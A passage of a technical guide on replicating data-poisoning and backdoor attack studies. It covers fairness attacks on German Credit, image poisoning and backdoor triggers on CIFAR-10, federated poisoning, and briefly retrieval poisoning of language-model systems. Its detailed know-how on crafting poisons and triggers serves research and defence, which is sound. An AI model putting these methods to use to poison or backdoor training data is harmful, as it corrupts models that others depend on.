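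The victim can calculate the average and spread used to rescale each column before or after the poisons are added. At a poison fraction of 1, copies of two people make up half of the training set, so if the victim calculates these values afterward, those two people shift everyone else's rescaled features. Using only the clean training data avoids this. Neither version should use the test records, which are supposed to be new to the model.

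#### The gender column

German Credit records gender and marital status in a single attribute. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's original documentation, code A92 means a divorced, separated or married woman, A95 means a single woman, and the other three codes mean men of different marital statuses. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) both use these codes to count 690 men and 310 women.

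However, the original documentation has severe errors. In the corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single. It is impossible to tell a person's sex from this code, so the 310 "women" probably include many men.

Researchers still use the old coding. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) puts single, divorced and separated men in one group, and single, divorced and separated women in another. Its description doesn't mention the code for married or widowed men, so a replicator would have to decide whether to drop these men or add them to the male group.

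The old coding is the right choice for matching Mehrabi and colleagues' curves, although the result provides little information about real men and women. The corrected data can't be used for a gender experiment. Age is a possible substitute, with 190 people aged 25 or under and 810 older, but using it would test the attack in a new setup.

#### Labels and costs

Both the 2021 survey and the 2022 credit-scoring paper treat good credit as the positive label, which is a reasonable default when a paper doesn't specify the label. A less obvious choice is how to weigh mistakes. The dataset's cost matrix assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad customer and 1 to rejecting a good one. If $p$ is the probability that a customer is good, approval has an expected cost of $5(1-p)$ and rejection a cost of $p$, so the model should approve only when $p$ exceeds 5/6.

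A model trained for accuracy uses an approval threshold of 1/2. Mehrabi and colleagues report plain test error and don't mention costs, so 1/2 is the better guess. A replicator who followed the archive's instructions on costs would approve far fewer people and start from a different level of unfairness.

### How far the split can move a fairness score

An 80-20 split of German Credit leaves 200 test cases. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, it contains 138 men and 62 women by the old coding. Suppose the model approves 70% of each group. The difference between the two approval rates then has a standard error of

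$$\sqrt{0.7\times0.3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{138}+\tfrac{1}{62}\right)}\approx 0.07$$

A model that treats both groups alike could therefore easily show a gap of 0.1 before any attack, and about one test set in 20 would show a gap above 0.14. Since the statistical parity difference (SPD) is an absolute value, these errors don't cancel out over repeated splits, and the model's average SPD would be about 0.056. For comparison, 72.3% of the men and 64.8% of the women in the data have good credit, a real gap of 0.075.

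The equality of opportunity difference (EOD) is even less certain, because it is computed only from people with a positive true label. If good credit is positive, the test set has about 100 such men and 40 such women, and the standard error at a 70% approval rate rises to 0.086. If bad credit is positive, it has only about 38 such men and 22 such women, and the standard error at a 70% rate is 0.12.

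Stratifying the split, which means forcing the test set to have the same mix as the full data, helps only a little. A random split usually puts between 50 and 74 women in the test set, and over that range the standard error of the SPD's underlying gap falls only from about 0.075 to 0.067. Most of the uncertainty comes from which women are in the test set rather than how many.

It is more useful to test the model on the same people before and after the attack. Suppose the attack changes the decision from rejected to approved for 10% of men, and from approved to rejected for 10% of women. The gap in approval rates then grows by 0.20. The standard error of this growth is about 0.046 if both measurements use the same test set, and about 0.10 if they use two independent test sets. A replication may still match the published increase even if its clean model has a different SPD from the published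 one.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The replicator divides the data into five parts and runs the whole attack five times, using a different part as the test set each time. Each record is then tested once, and the standard error of the gap falls to roughly 0.03. This takes five times as much computation, and the score is not calculated in quite the same way as the original.

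### When the attacker optimises on the test set

The influence attack on fairness optimises its poisons on the test set, so information leaks into them from the data used for scoring. Each step widens the gap among those specific 200 test people. Some of that increase would carry over to other applicants, but some of it comes from accidents of the sample, such as several women who happen to lie close to the decision boundary. The attack has enough freedom to fit these accidents because its two distinct poisons, with more than 35 columns each after encoding, have over 70 adjustable numbers between them, while the test set has only 62 women.

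Keeping the best pass makes the problem worse. If sets of poisons were equally effective on the whole population, and their measured gaps had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.07, then on average the best of 10 sets would look 0.11 more effective than it is, and the best of 100 would look 0.18 more effective. Successive passes of a real attack resemble each other and use the same test people, so the inflation is smaller, but selection still pushes the score upwards.

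Scoring on a separate third set removes the leak, but with only 1,000 records it means either a less precise measurement or less training data. Splitting the test set in half raises the standard error of the gap from 0.07 to 0.10. Taking 200 records from the training data avoids this increase, but leaves the victim with 600 clean records instead of 800 and, at the same poison fraction, a quarter fewer poisons.

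Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, use a three-way split for a related purpose. They divide their image data into training, test and validation sets in the ratio 10:1:1, tune settings on the validation data and report accuracy on the test data. For CIFAR-10, this gives the usual 50,000 training images but a different set of images from the standard split, and it reduces the test set from 10,000 to 5,000.

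For the fairness attack, a replicator can report scores on both the attacker's own set and the separate set. The first score should be compared with the published curve, and the second estimates the effect on new people. The difference between them estimates the leak.

An attack meant to fool the model on a single chosen image can legitimately be scored on that image, but the result doesn't measure how well the attack works on similar images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally after training the victim, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. A replicator whose data loader randomly flips test images would therefore see a much weaker attack.

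### Fixed and random class pairs

An attack on one image also needs a target class and a base class, the class that supplies the images to poison. The original feature collision experiments mostly used airplanes as targets and frogs as bases, while the convex polytope experiments used frogs as targets and ships as bases. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared these fixed pairs with pairs drawn at random for each trial:

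| Attack | Fixed pair | Success with the fixed pair | Success with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | airplane as frog | 80% ± 4.00 | 92% ± 2.71 |
| Convex polytope | frog as ship | 83% ± 3.76 | 88% ± 3.25 |

They describe the effect of class pairs as dramatic, but these figures are more modest. The 5-point difference for convex polytope is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 12-point difference for feature collision is harder to attribute to chance. In both cases the original pair was, if anything, harder than average, so these results don't support the suspicion that the original researchers picked easy classes.

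Xu and colleagues' results for gradient matching show that individual pairs can still matter a great deal, but an average over random pairs hides this. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of different classes, and 100 random trials would cover only about 60 of them, mostly once or twice each. That is enough to estimate the average success rate, but not the rate for any one pair.

Attacks should be compared on the same targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark does this by assigning targets and base images randomly from a seed, so that no attack gets easier ones. For a replication, the original targets are better, if the paper or code identifies them.

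The clean model may also already misclassify a random target. The small AlexNet in the feature collision baseline classifies only about 74% of test images correctly before poisoning. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it already gives about 3% of random targets the label the attacker wants. Replicators can exclude these targets or subtract the success rate of a run without poisons. Counting these targets as successes hardly affects a 92% success rate, but it can account for most of a 4% one.

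### Data for pre-training and fine-tuning

Three of the four image attacks in the 2021 benchmark came from two-stage experiments. The victim starts with an already trained network (pre-training), then adapts it using new data that include the poisons (fine-tuning). The replicator has to choose data for both stages. In the rebuilt baselines, the two datasets overlapped, so the network had already seen clean copies of nearly all the fine-tuning data.

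To separate pre-training from fine-tuning, Schwarzschild and colleagues used networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Feature collision succeeded in 16% of trials instead of 92%, the hidden-trigger backdoor in 25% instead of 69%, and the clean-label backdoor in 2% instead of 86%. Convex polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100%.

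The experiment changed more than whether the data were separate, so it doesn't show that separate data protect the victim from most attacks. All the victims were now ResNet-18 networks, and in another test, switching to this network while keeping the shared data was enough to cut feature collision to 4% and the hidden-trigger backdoor to 18%. The separation therefore doesn't explain these two drops, and may even have helped the attacker. The clean-label backdoor was at a different disadvantage, because its baseline victim was trained from scratch and the new one was not.

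Convex polytope is the cleanest comparison because its baseline already used a ResNet-18. A likely reason for its improvement is that a network pre-trained on other classes separates the CIFAR-10 classes less sharply, which makes it easier to surround a target with poisons from the wrong class. But the perfect score depends on the rest of the setup. The final benchmark also keeps the two datasets separate, but convex polytope reaches only 33% there, with 25 poisons among 2,500 images and a perturbation bound of 8/255 instead of 25.5/255.

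### Why a percentage doesn't define the poison budget

Papers often give the poison budget as a percentage, which leaves the replicator free to shrink the dataset to save time. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this is safe. They poisoned 1% of the training set every time, but increased its size from 500 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and otherwise kept each attack's baseline setup:

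| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The ranking of attacks with a 1% budget changes with dataset size. Convex polytope is the strongest attack on the smallest dataset and the weakest on the largest, while the clean-label backdoor shows the opposite pattern.

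At a fixed poisoning percentage, a larger dataset has more poisons and more clean images, and attacks respond differently to these numbers. In feature collision, each poison moves towards the target separately, so additional poisons put more wrongly labelled points beside it. In convex polytope, a handful of poisons can surround the target, so hundreds more may add little, while thousands of additional clean images help the model learn the target's true class. A backdoor attack needs enough patched images for the model to learn the patch, which may explain why the clean-label backdoor's success rate stays near zero up to 200 poisons and then climbs steeply.

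Dataset size also changes how many updates the victim trains for. With batches of 128 images, one epoch takes 4 updates for 500 images and 391 for 50,000. The convex polytope victim fine-tunes for 10 epochs, so it trains for 40 updates in the smallest experiment and 3,910 in the largest. A replicator who shrinks the dataset has to either accept fewer updates or train for more epochs.

Most of these figures come from only about 50 trials, so they are noisier than they look. The smallest convex polytope experiment also appears to have the same setup as that attack's baseline, with 5 poisons in 500 images, yet one succeeded in 100% of trials and the other in 88%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two runs probably differed in some unstated choice. A gap of that size is much too small to account for the large trends.

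The ranking changes with the dataset size and the number of poisons, even when all the attacks share one setup. In the benchmark's own fine-tuning test, convex polytope has a higher success rate than feature collision with 25 poisons among 2,500 images (33% against 22%), but a lower one with 500 among 50,000 (4% against 18%). When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the 2,500 images fixed and raised the number of poisons from 25 to 250, feature collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93%, and convex polytope's only from 33% to 49%.

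The share of the class that is poisoned can also matter, since these attacks take all their poisons from one class. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the dataset is 10% of a class. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, 1% would be an entire class. With 1,000 equal classes, poisoning 10% of one class would change 0.01% of the data.

The class share is also easier to relate to what a real attacker could do. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. A complete description of the budget therefore includes the number of poisons, the sizes of the training set and the poisoned class, and whether the poisons replace clean examples or add to them. The difference between count and share also matters in language-model training.

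### Dividing the data among clients

In federated learning, the data stay with many clients, such as phones or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates into one shared model. Most standard datasets aren't divided among clients, so researchers also have to simulate the clients and decide which examples each one holds.

In an independent and identically distributed (IID) split, every client gets a random sample with the same mix of classes. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers on defences against federated poisoning. Close to half used IID data, and another 22% used data that was already grouped into natural clients, such as handwriting sorted by writer. Most of the others created uneven clients artificially.

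A common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. With ten classes, each class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, and the standard deviation of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{10\alpha+1}}$$

This is about 12 percentage points at $\alpha=0.5$ and 21 at $\alpha=0.1$. The parameter $\alpha$ doesn't determine how many examples each client gets, and in Khan and colleagues' Dirichlet data the clients also vary widely in size.

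Another method, which Khan and colleagues call FCJ, divides the clients into one group per class. Each group gets a fraction $b$ of its own class, and the other groups share the rest. Within a group, the data are IID. The 2025 paper gives each of the other groups a fraction $b/(C-1)$ of the class, where $C$ is the number of classes, but the fractions then add up to $2b$, which equals 1 only when $b$ is 0.5. The formula should presumably be $(1-b)/(C-1)$, which divides each class evenly at $b=0.1$ with ten classes, as the paper describes.

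The choice between the two methods has a large effect on accuracy under attack. In the 2025 study, Khan and colleagues trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with 20% of clients malicious. The server's defense was a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. As the clients became more uneven, accuracy under attack fell from 84% to 75% with FCJ clients and from 80% to 59% with Dirichlet clients.

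Without an attack, accuracy on the most uneven splits was 84% for FCJ and 86% for Dirichlet, so the attack lowered accuracy by about 9 points in one case and 27 in the other. Khan and colleagues explain that when honest clients differ more, their updates spread out and a malicious update is harder to spot. Their attacker alters the updates directly, which gives it more power than poisoning a client's data would.

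The dataset matters just as much. In the 2023 study, an attack of this kind lowered accuracy from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10, but only from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A replicator who used MNIST because it is quick to train on would find the attack almost harmless.

Uneven client data has no consistent effect on attacks that do poison data. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations, comparing IID client data with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.5$. The table gives the success rates of three backdoor attacks, averaged over the defences. BadNets, the standard backdoor attack, gives every malicious client the same patch. The distributed backdoor gives each malicious client a different piece of the patch and also amplifies their updates. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs, such as digits from historical documents.

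| Attack | MNIST, FedSGD | MNIST, FedOpt | CIFAR-10, FedSGD | CIFAR-10, FedOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 50.1% → 89.8% | 63.0% → 90.2% | 71.5% → 73.6% | 72.7% → 78.8% |
| Distributed backdoor | 45.1% → 18.4% | 59.1% → 35.7% | 62.0% → 54.4% | 65.3% → 71.4% |
| Edge-case | 70.7% → 31.9% | 57.5% → 78.9% | 45.5% → 47.9% | 33.9% → 34.7% |

(Each cell gives the rate for IID clients, then for Dirichlet clients. In FedSGD, clients send an update after every training step; in FedOpt, they take several steps first.)

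On MNIST with FedSGD, the edge-case attack is the strongest of the three when client data is IID, but BadNets is by far the strongest when it is uneven. Uneven data makes the edge-case attack weaker with FedSGD but stronger with FedOpt. On CIFAR-10, the differences are mostly small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of uneven data on these attacks remains unclear. The random division of the data may be part of the reason, because a malicious client can only poison the examples it holds, and an uneven division may give it very few from the class it needs. A different seed for the division could then change the result even at the same $\alpha$.

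The replicator must also decide how often malicious clients take part. Many experiments include a fixed number of them in every round, but real servers usually pick clients at random. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that picks 10 of 100 clients per round. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round.

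Chen and colleagues re-implemented federated attacks with random participation and more realistic clients. The attacks' success became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal performance.

*BackFed* (2025) provides standard datasets, attacker assumptions and measures for federated backdoors, so that new comparisons at least start from the same choices. Old results may still be impossible to match, because bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their published success rates, according to the code review in the conference version of *BackFed*.

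## Rebuilding the attack: starting points, limits, triggers and rival methods

Most attack papers state the loss the attacker optimises, the poison budget and the perturbation bound, but they are less consistent about reporting where the search for poisons starts, how long it runs and how the program keeps each poison within its limits. The same optimisation problem can have many good and bad solutions, and these choices affect which one the program finds.

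### Where the search starts

Papers usually say that the poisons start as random examples from a certain class. The replicator still has to choose the random seed, decide whether to change the labels, and find out whether the original researchers discarded weak starting points.

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) explains why the labels matter. Its attack makes a classifier less fair by moving poisoned points in the direction that raises the attacker's loss, as the influence attack does. If the model already predicts a point's label at its starting position, a small move barely changes the trained model, so the gradient is close to zero and the point may stay where it started. Solans and colleagues therefore draw starting points at random from the data and flip their labels.

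In their influence attack on fairness, Mehrabi and colleagues draw a "positive" poison from the advantaged group. "Positive" could describe a person who already has a positive label, or anyone the attacker gives one. In the first case, the poison may start beyond the hinge loss's margin, where it can't move. The attack would then work for some seeds and do nothing for others. A replicator can check for this by printing how far each poison moves in the first few passes.

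In image attacks, the choice of base images can matter more than the rest of the crafting code. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) ran existing attacks from synthetic base images instead of random ones, using an image generator steered slightly towards the attacker's goal. With 50 poisons in CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% for gradient matching and from 1.54% to 17.58% for the hidden-trigger backdoor. With 200 poisons, it rose from 10% to 30% for feature collision.

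The starting images account for only part of this gain, because Souri and colleagues also crafted more poisons than they needed and kept those with the lowest attack loss. The success rates for gradient matching and feature collision are all multiples of 10%, which suggests few trials. Still, a replicator who can't reach a published rate should check whether the original researchers selected their base images or filtered the finished poisons.

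### Optimisers, steps and crafting networks

Papers often name the optimiser and give a maximum number of steps, but leave out the condition for stopping earlier. Schwarzschild and colleagues used these settings for their rebuilt baselines:

| Attack | Optimiser and step size | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | step size 0.0001 | at most 1,200 steps |
| Convex polytope | Adam, learning rate 0.04 | at most 4,000 steps, or until the loss reaches 0.000001 |
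| Clean-label backdoor | projected gradient steps of 4/255 | 20 steps |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | SGD, learning rate 0.001, multiplied by 0.95 every 2,000 steps | at most 5,000 steps |

Only the convex polytope attack has an explicit early-stopping condition. For feature collision, the list also lacks a value for β, the weight of the penalty that keeps each poison close to its base image. A replicator who sets β too high will get poisons that look clean but don't work.

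The same learning rate gives different step sizes under different optimisers. Adam rescales the gradient, so its first step moves every pixel by about the learning rate, however large the loss is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a rate of 0.04 is about 10/255, which is enough to cross a bound of 8/255 in one step. SGD multiplies the rate by the raw gradient, so summing a loss instead of averaging it lengthens every step. Changing the optimiser therefore means retuning the learning rate.

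More optimisation steps don't always make an attack more successful. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) measures their effect on adversarial images, which fool a trained model without poisoning its training data. The attacker optimises these images on substitute models, as many poisoning attackers do. Most of the gain came in the first 10,000 steps, and going from 15,000 to 20,000 added at most 2 to 3 percentage points. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, success peaked at 10,000 steps and then fell slightly, probably because the images had overfitted to the substitute models.

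The number of networks used for crafting involves a similar trade-off. Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted 250 poisons on one network or on several, then tested them on a known network and on black-box victims:

| Attack | Known network: one → several | Black-box victims: one → several |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 93% → 79% | 17% → 69% |
| Convex polytope | 49% → 47% | 5% → 37% |

A replicator who crafts on a single network to save time could therefore make an attack look useless against unfamiliar victims.

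Some attacks are so slow that researchers leave them out of comparisons. Xu and colleagues omitted convex polytope because one run took over an hour on a modern graphics card, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision and 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope, a newer variant of convex polytope. A thousand runs would occupy the card for about six weeks. Running fewer steps makes the attack practical but may weaken it. The replicator can check by recording whether the crafting loss was still falling at the cut-off.

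### Keeping poisons within their limits

For a perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, the program usually takes an optimisation step and then clips every pixel back to the allowed range:

$$x_j \leftarrow \min\left(\max\left(x_j,\; b_j-\varepsilon\right),\; b_j+\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $b_j$ is the pixel's value in the base image. Papers nearly always state $\varepsilon$, but the replicator has to decide which scale it applies to and which image counts as the base.

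The perturbation limit is easy to apply at the wrong scale when the network takes normalised images. Normalisation typically divides CIFAR-10 pixels by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the program limits the perturbation to 8/255 in normalised units, the real pixels can change by only about 2/255. This is four times stricter than the paper's limit, and the program gives no error message.

It can also be unclear which image the bound is measured from. Souri and colleagues measure it from their generated images, so a poison can satisfy the bound and still differ greatly from every real photograph. Feature collision has the same ambiguity because the attacker first blends each base image with the target at 30% opacity. If a bound of 8/255 is measured from the original base image, clipping weakens the blend wherever the base and target differ by more than about 27 of the 255 levels. Measuring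 from the blended image instead leaves the blend intact.

#### Tightening the bound to 8/255

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested each attack with a bound of 8/255 and found very different effects:

| Attack | Original limit | Success with the original limit | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | a penalty, no bound | 92% ± 2.71 | 7% ± 2.55 |
| Convex polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% ± 3.25 | 80% ± 4.00 |
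| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86% ± 3.47 | 10% ± 3.00 |

The hidden-trigger backdoor reached 59% at 8/255, but the conflicting values for its baseline make the size of the drop uncertain.

In feature collision, each poison has to match the target's features by itself, which can require large changes to the pixels. The penalty allowed such changes, and one poison made from a cat image was unrecognisable. The victim also retrained all its layers, so the features could shift after the poisons were crafted. Blending a copy of the target into a poison helps the poison stay close to the target, but a tight bound left little room for this.

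Feature collision can succeed at 8/255 despite the 7% success rate. In the benchmark's fine-tuning test, which uses the same bound, it succeeded in 93% of trials with 250 poisons. The victim in that test retrained only its last layer, so the features stayed as the attacker had left them.

The convex polytope attack has an easier task, because its poisons only need to surround the target as a group. Its baseline victim also retrained only the last layer. The 8-point drop is about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance.

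For the clean-label backdoor, a tighter bound weakens the distortion, so the model can learn from the picture and ignore the patch. The bound may also have weakened the patch directly, since Schwarzschild and colleagues say it applies to the image after the patch is added. A black or white patch can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, but clipping to the bound would reduce this to 8. A replicator who clips the image before adding the patch would train the victim on a much more visible trigger.

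The bound also had large effects in later results. With 50 poisons, Souri and colleagues' version of gradient matching succeeded in 10% of trials at 8/255, 40% at 12/255 and 70% at 16/255. The standard version succeeded in 0%, 0% and 20% at the same bounds. A replicator who tested only the standard version at 8/255 and 12/255 might conclude that the bound made no difference. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, success was near zero for every model at a bound of 4 and substantially higher at 16.

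Other attacks reach a plateau. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the success of an attack on a medical search system rises with the bound and then levels off. *Confundo* (2026), which plants text in documents a language model searches, is "largely insensitive to hyperparameter choices", and its success levels off at about 32 words. However, leaving out the optimisation of the text's effect on the model's answer reduced its success rate to single digits. An attack can therefore tolerate different numerical settings and still depend heavily on a component that a replicator might omit.

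### The trigger's size and pattern

Backdoor papers normally give the patch's size and position, and often show a picture of it. A replicator needs the exact pixel values, and has to know whether the patch is opaque and whether the training and test patches are identical. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three sizes on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | 3×3 patch | 5×5 patch | 8×8 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
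| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% (baseline) |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% (baseline) | 97% | 100% |

An 8×8 patch covers 6.25% of the image, and a 3×3 patch covers less than 1%. A small patch hardly changes an image's features, so the patched images that the hidden-trigger poisons imitate have features much like those of ordinary source-class images. The training set contains thousands of correctly labelled source-class images, which outweigh the poisons. At test time, a small patch also moves an image's features only slightly towards those of the poisons.

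Comparing the two attacks with their original patches would therefore be misleading. With 3×3 patches, the clean-label backdoor leads by 86% to 20%, compared with 86% to 69% in the published baselines.

A patch's pattern can matter even more than its size. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the clean-label backdoor the hidden-trigger backdoor's patch, shrunk to 3×3, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%. The hidden-trigger backdoor still reached 51% with the clean-label patch, enlarged to 8×8.

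A likely explanation is that the clean-label victim has to learn the patch from the training images, where a faint or smooth pattern of nine pixels is hard to learn. Shrinking a detailed patch can produce such a pattern, because averaging neighbouring pixels lowers the contrast. Picking single pixels would preserve more contrast, so the resizing method is another choice to record. The hidden-trigger attack depends less on the pattern because its crafting step adapts the poisons to whichever patch the attacker uses.

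The benchmark fixes the patch size at 5×5 but lets each attacker choose the pattern. This makes its backdoor scores fairer than the original ones, but two entries can still score differently just because their patterns differ.

### Rebuilding a rival attack

Researchers who propose a new attack often re-implement an older one as a baseline, but they have more reason to tune their own attack than the baseline.

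Mehrabi and colleagues compared their fairness attacks with the one by Solans and colleagues. They took the rival's loss but optimised it with the influence attack, which they had found to be a strong way of maximising a loss and also used for their own method. The rebuilt rival differs from the original in most other respects:

| | Solans and colleagues' attack | Mehrabi and colleagues' version |
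|---|---|---|
| Distinct poisons | many, optimised one at a time | two, copied until the budget is full |
| Starting points | random examples with flipped labels | one random positive and one random negative example |
| Limits | each feature stays between a lower and an upper bound | the poison must pass an anomaly detector |
| End of the search | when the loss almost stops changing | not stated |
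| Data for the attacker's loss | a separate validation set | the test set |

These differences bias the comparison in both directions. Using two copied points weakens the rival method, because they have less freedom than dozens of separate ones, but optimising on the test set makes it look stronger.

If both attacks use the same starting points, limits and optimiser, any difference in the results should come from the loss each one maximises. This is a sound way to test whether one loss is better than another, but it doesn't show that Mehrabi and colleagues' attack is better than the complete attack by Solans and colleagues.

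The choice of attack procedure alone can change how unfair a model becomes, as *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) shows with results on COMPAS. The attacked models were trained under a fairness constraint, and their fairness gap is the larger of the differences in error rates between the two groups. At one setting of the constraint, the clean model had a gap of 0.082. Three of Koh and colleagues' procedures, all aimed at lowering accuracy, changed it to 0.081, 0.142 and 0.075.

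The choice of loss also affects the results. In Van and colleagues' procedure, switching from a loss based only on accuracy to one based only on fairness raised the gap from 0.061 to 0.185, while the model's accuracy stayed near 80%.

#### How a shared procedure can favour one loss

Even a shared procedure can suit one loss better. Solans and colleagues' loss adds up the losses of $p$ unprivileged people and $m$ privileged people, and weights the latter by $p/m$:

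$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\ell_k+\frac{p}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_j=p\left(\bar\ell_{\text{unprivileged}}+\bar\ell_{\text{privileged}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages. With 62 women and 138 men in a German Credit test set, the rival method's loss is 62 times the sum of the two averages, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues' fairness term is an average over everyone. The same step size can therefore move the rival's poisons much further on each pass. A fair comparison would tune the step size separately for each loss.

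A replicator could also get the labels in this formula wrong. Solans and colleagues label every unprivileged person as positive and every privileged person as negative when they calculate the attacker's loss. Maximising that loss pushes the model to reject unprivileged people and accept privileged ones. Mehrabi and colleagues reprint the formula and the weight but don't mention the relabelling. A replicator who used the true labels would build an attack that raises both groups' errors but isn't designed to make them unequal. It would probably be a weak fairness attack because of the replicator's mistake, not because of a flaw in the rival method.

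Solans and colleagues also describe the loss as a difference between the two groups' average losses, although their formula adds them. The plus sign is correct with their labels, because a minus sign would push the model towards rejecting everyone.

A replication can reuse the original study's re-implementation of a rival attack. On GitHub, imandrealombardo's *Reproducibility of Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* lists the commands for Tafuro and colleagues' code. The commands for the Solans baseline and the influence attack on fairness run the same program, with the same 10,000 iterations and the same option for the stopping rule, which Tafuro and colleagues had found to affect the attacks' strength. Tafuro and colleagues used this code to test whether the influence attack on fairness outperforms the Solans attack on all three datasets. Whatever the result, the test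 applies to Mehrabi and colleagues' version of the Solans attack.

Nalmpantis and colleagues concluded from their own implementation that the new attacks outperform existing ones. Their result is stronger evidence about the code they ran, but it applies to the original rival attack only if they also rebuilt that attack's procedure.

Solans and colleagues released their code, so a replicator can run both losses in both procedures. If the new loss does better in both, the claim is fairly secure. If each loss outperforms the other in its own procedure, the published ranking depended on the procedure.

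#### Unequal limits and unequal tries

Zhu and colleagues compared the convex polytope attack, which bounded its perturbations, with feature collision, which only penalized them. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the two methods had never been compared on equal terms. A penalty can allow large changes to a few pixels, but a heavy one can also discourage small changes that a bound would permit. To tell which attack this difference favored, one would have to measure how much each altered its images.

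The ranking of the two attacks still changes between datasets when both have a bound of 8/255. In the benchmark's fine-tuning tests with a known network, convex polytope leads feature collision on CIFAR-10 by 33% to 22%, or by 24% to 16% according to the appendix. On TinyImageNet, feature collision leads by 49% to 14%.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested their fairness attack against earlier ones on four types of model and reported that the older attacks don't work well across all of them. Many of those attacks need usable gradients, so an experimenter attacking a model without them, such as a decision tree, has to craft the poisons on a substitute model. Solans and colleagues had already found that poisons crafted on logistic regression had less effect on decision trees and random forests than on support vector machines. An older attack's score may therefore depend on which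 substitute the experimenter chose.

Chan and Tong's method also generates several candidate sets of poisons and keeps the one that scores best on an evaluation dataset. A replicator should give the rival methods the same number of tries and the same data for choosing the best one. Chan and Tong use "EOD" for the equalised odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues' "EOD" covers only the gap in true positive rates. The newer measure is therefore never smaller for the same model, and comparing the two papers' numbers directly would make the newer attack look stronger.

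## Training the victim: optimiser, augmentation, architecture and regularisation

Attack papers tend to describe in detail how the poisons are crafted, but cover the victim's training in a few lines. According to *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), earlier backdoor studies often kept the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) fixed or didn't report it. When details are missing, a replicator uses a familiar training recipe, which may differ a great deal from the original.

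The victim's training recipe matters because poisons only work if the model learns from them as the attacker intended. The poisons may have no effect if the model doesn't fit them closely or if its features shift during training. A model that has learned the target's true class very well is also harder to poison.

### Augmentation and the optimiser

None of the baselines that Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt includes augmentation, although it is standard in image research. Schwarzschild and colleagues then added normalisation and augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips), using Adam or SGD:

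| Attack | Baseline | Adam, normalised and augmented | SGD, normalised and augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 42% ± 4.94 | 51% ± 5.00 |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 37% ± 4.83 | 12% ± 3.25 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | – | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | – | 11% ± 3.13 |

The hidden-trigger backdoor gives the clearest evidence about augmentation because its baseline already used SGD and normalisation. Adding only augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 11%. It also raised this victim network's accuracy on clean test images from 77% to 84%, and ResNet-18's from 87% to 95%. A network that recognises new images better probably also classifies the target more confidently, so the poisons have to change its output more to cause a misclassification.

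In the feature collision experiment, augmentation also stopped the network from memorising its training data. With Adam, the small AlexNet's training accuracy fell from 99.99% to 90.35%, so it misclassified about one training image in ten. An attack that relies on the victim fitting a few odd images is less effective against such a model.

The appendix states that augmentation was used in pre-training, but not whether the victim also flipped and cropped the poisons during fine-tuning. Flipping and cropping would change each poison's features on every pass, so they would match the target's less precisely. A replicator has to decide separately for each stage whether to use augmentation.

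#### How a crop can remove the trigger

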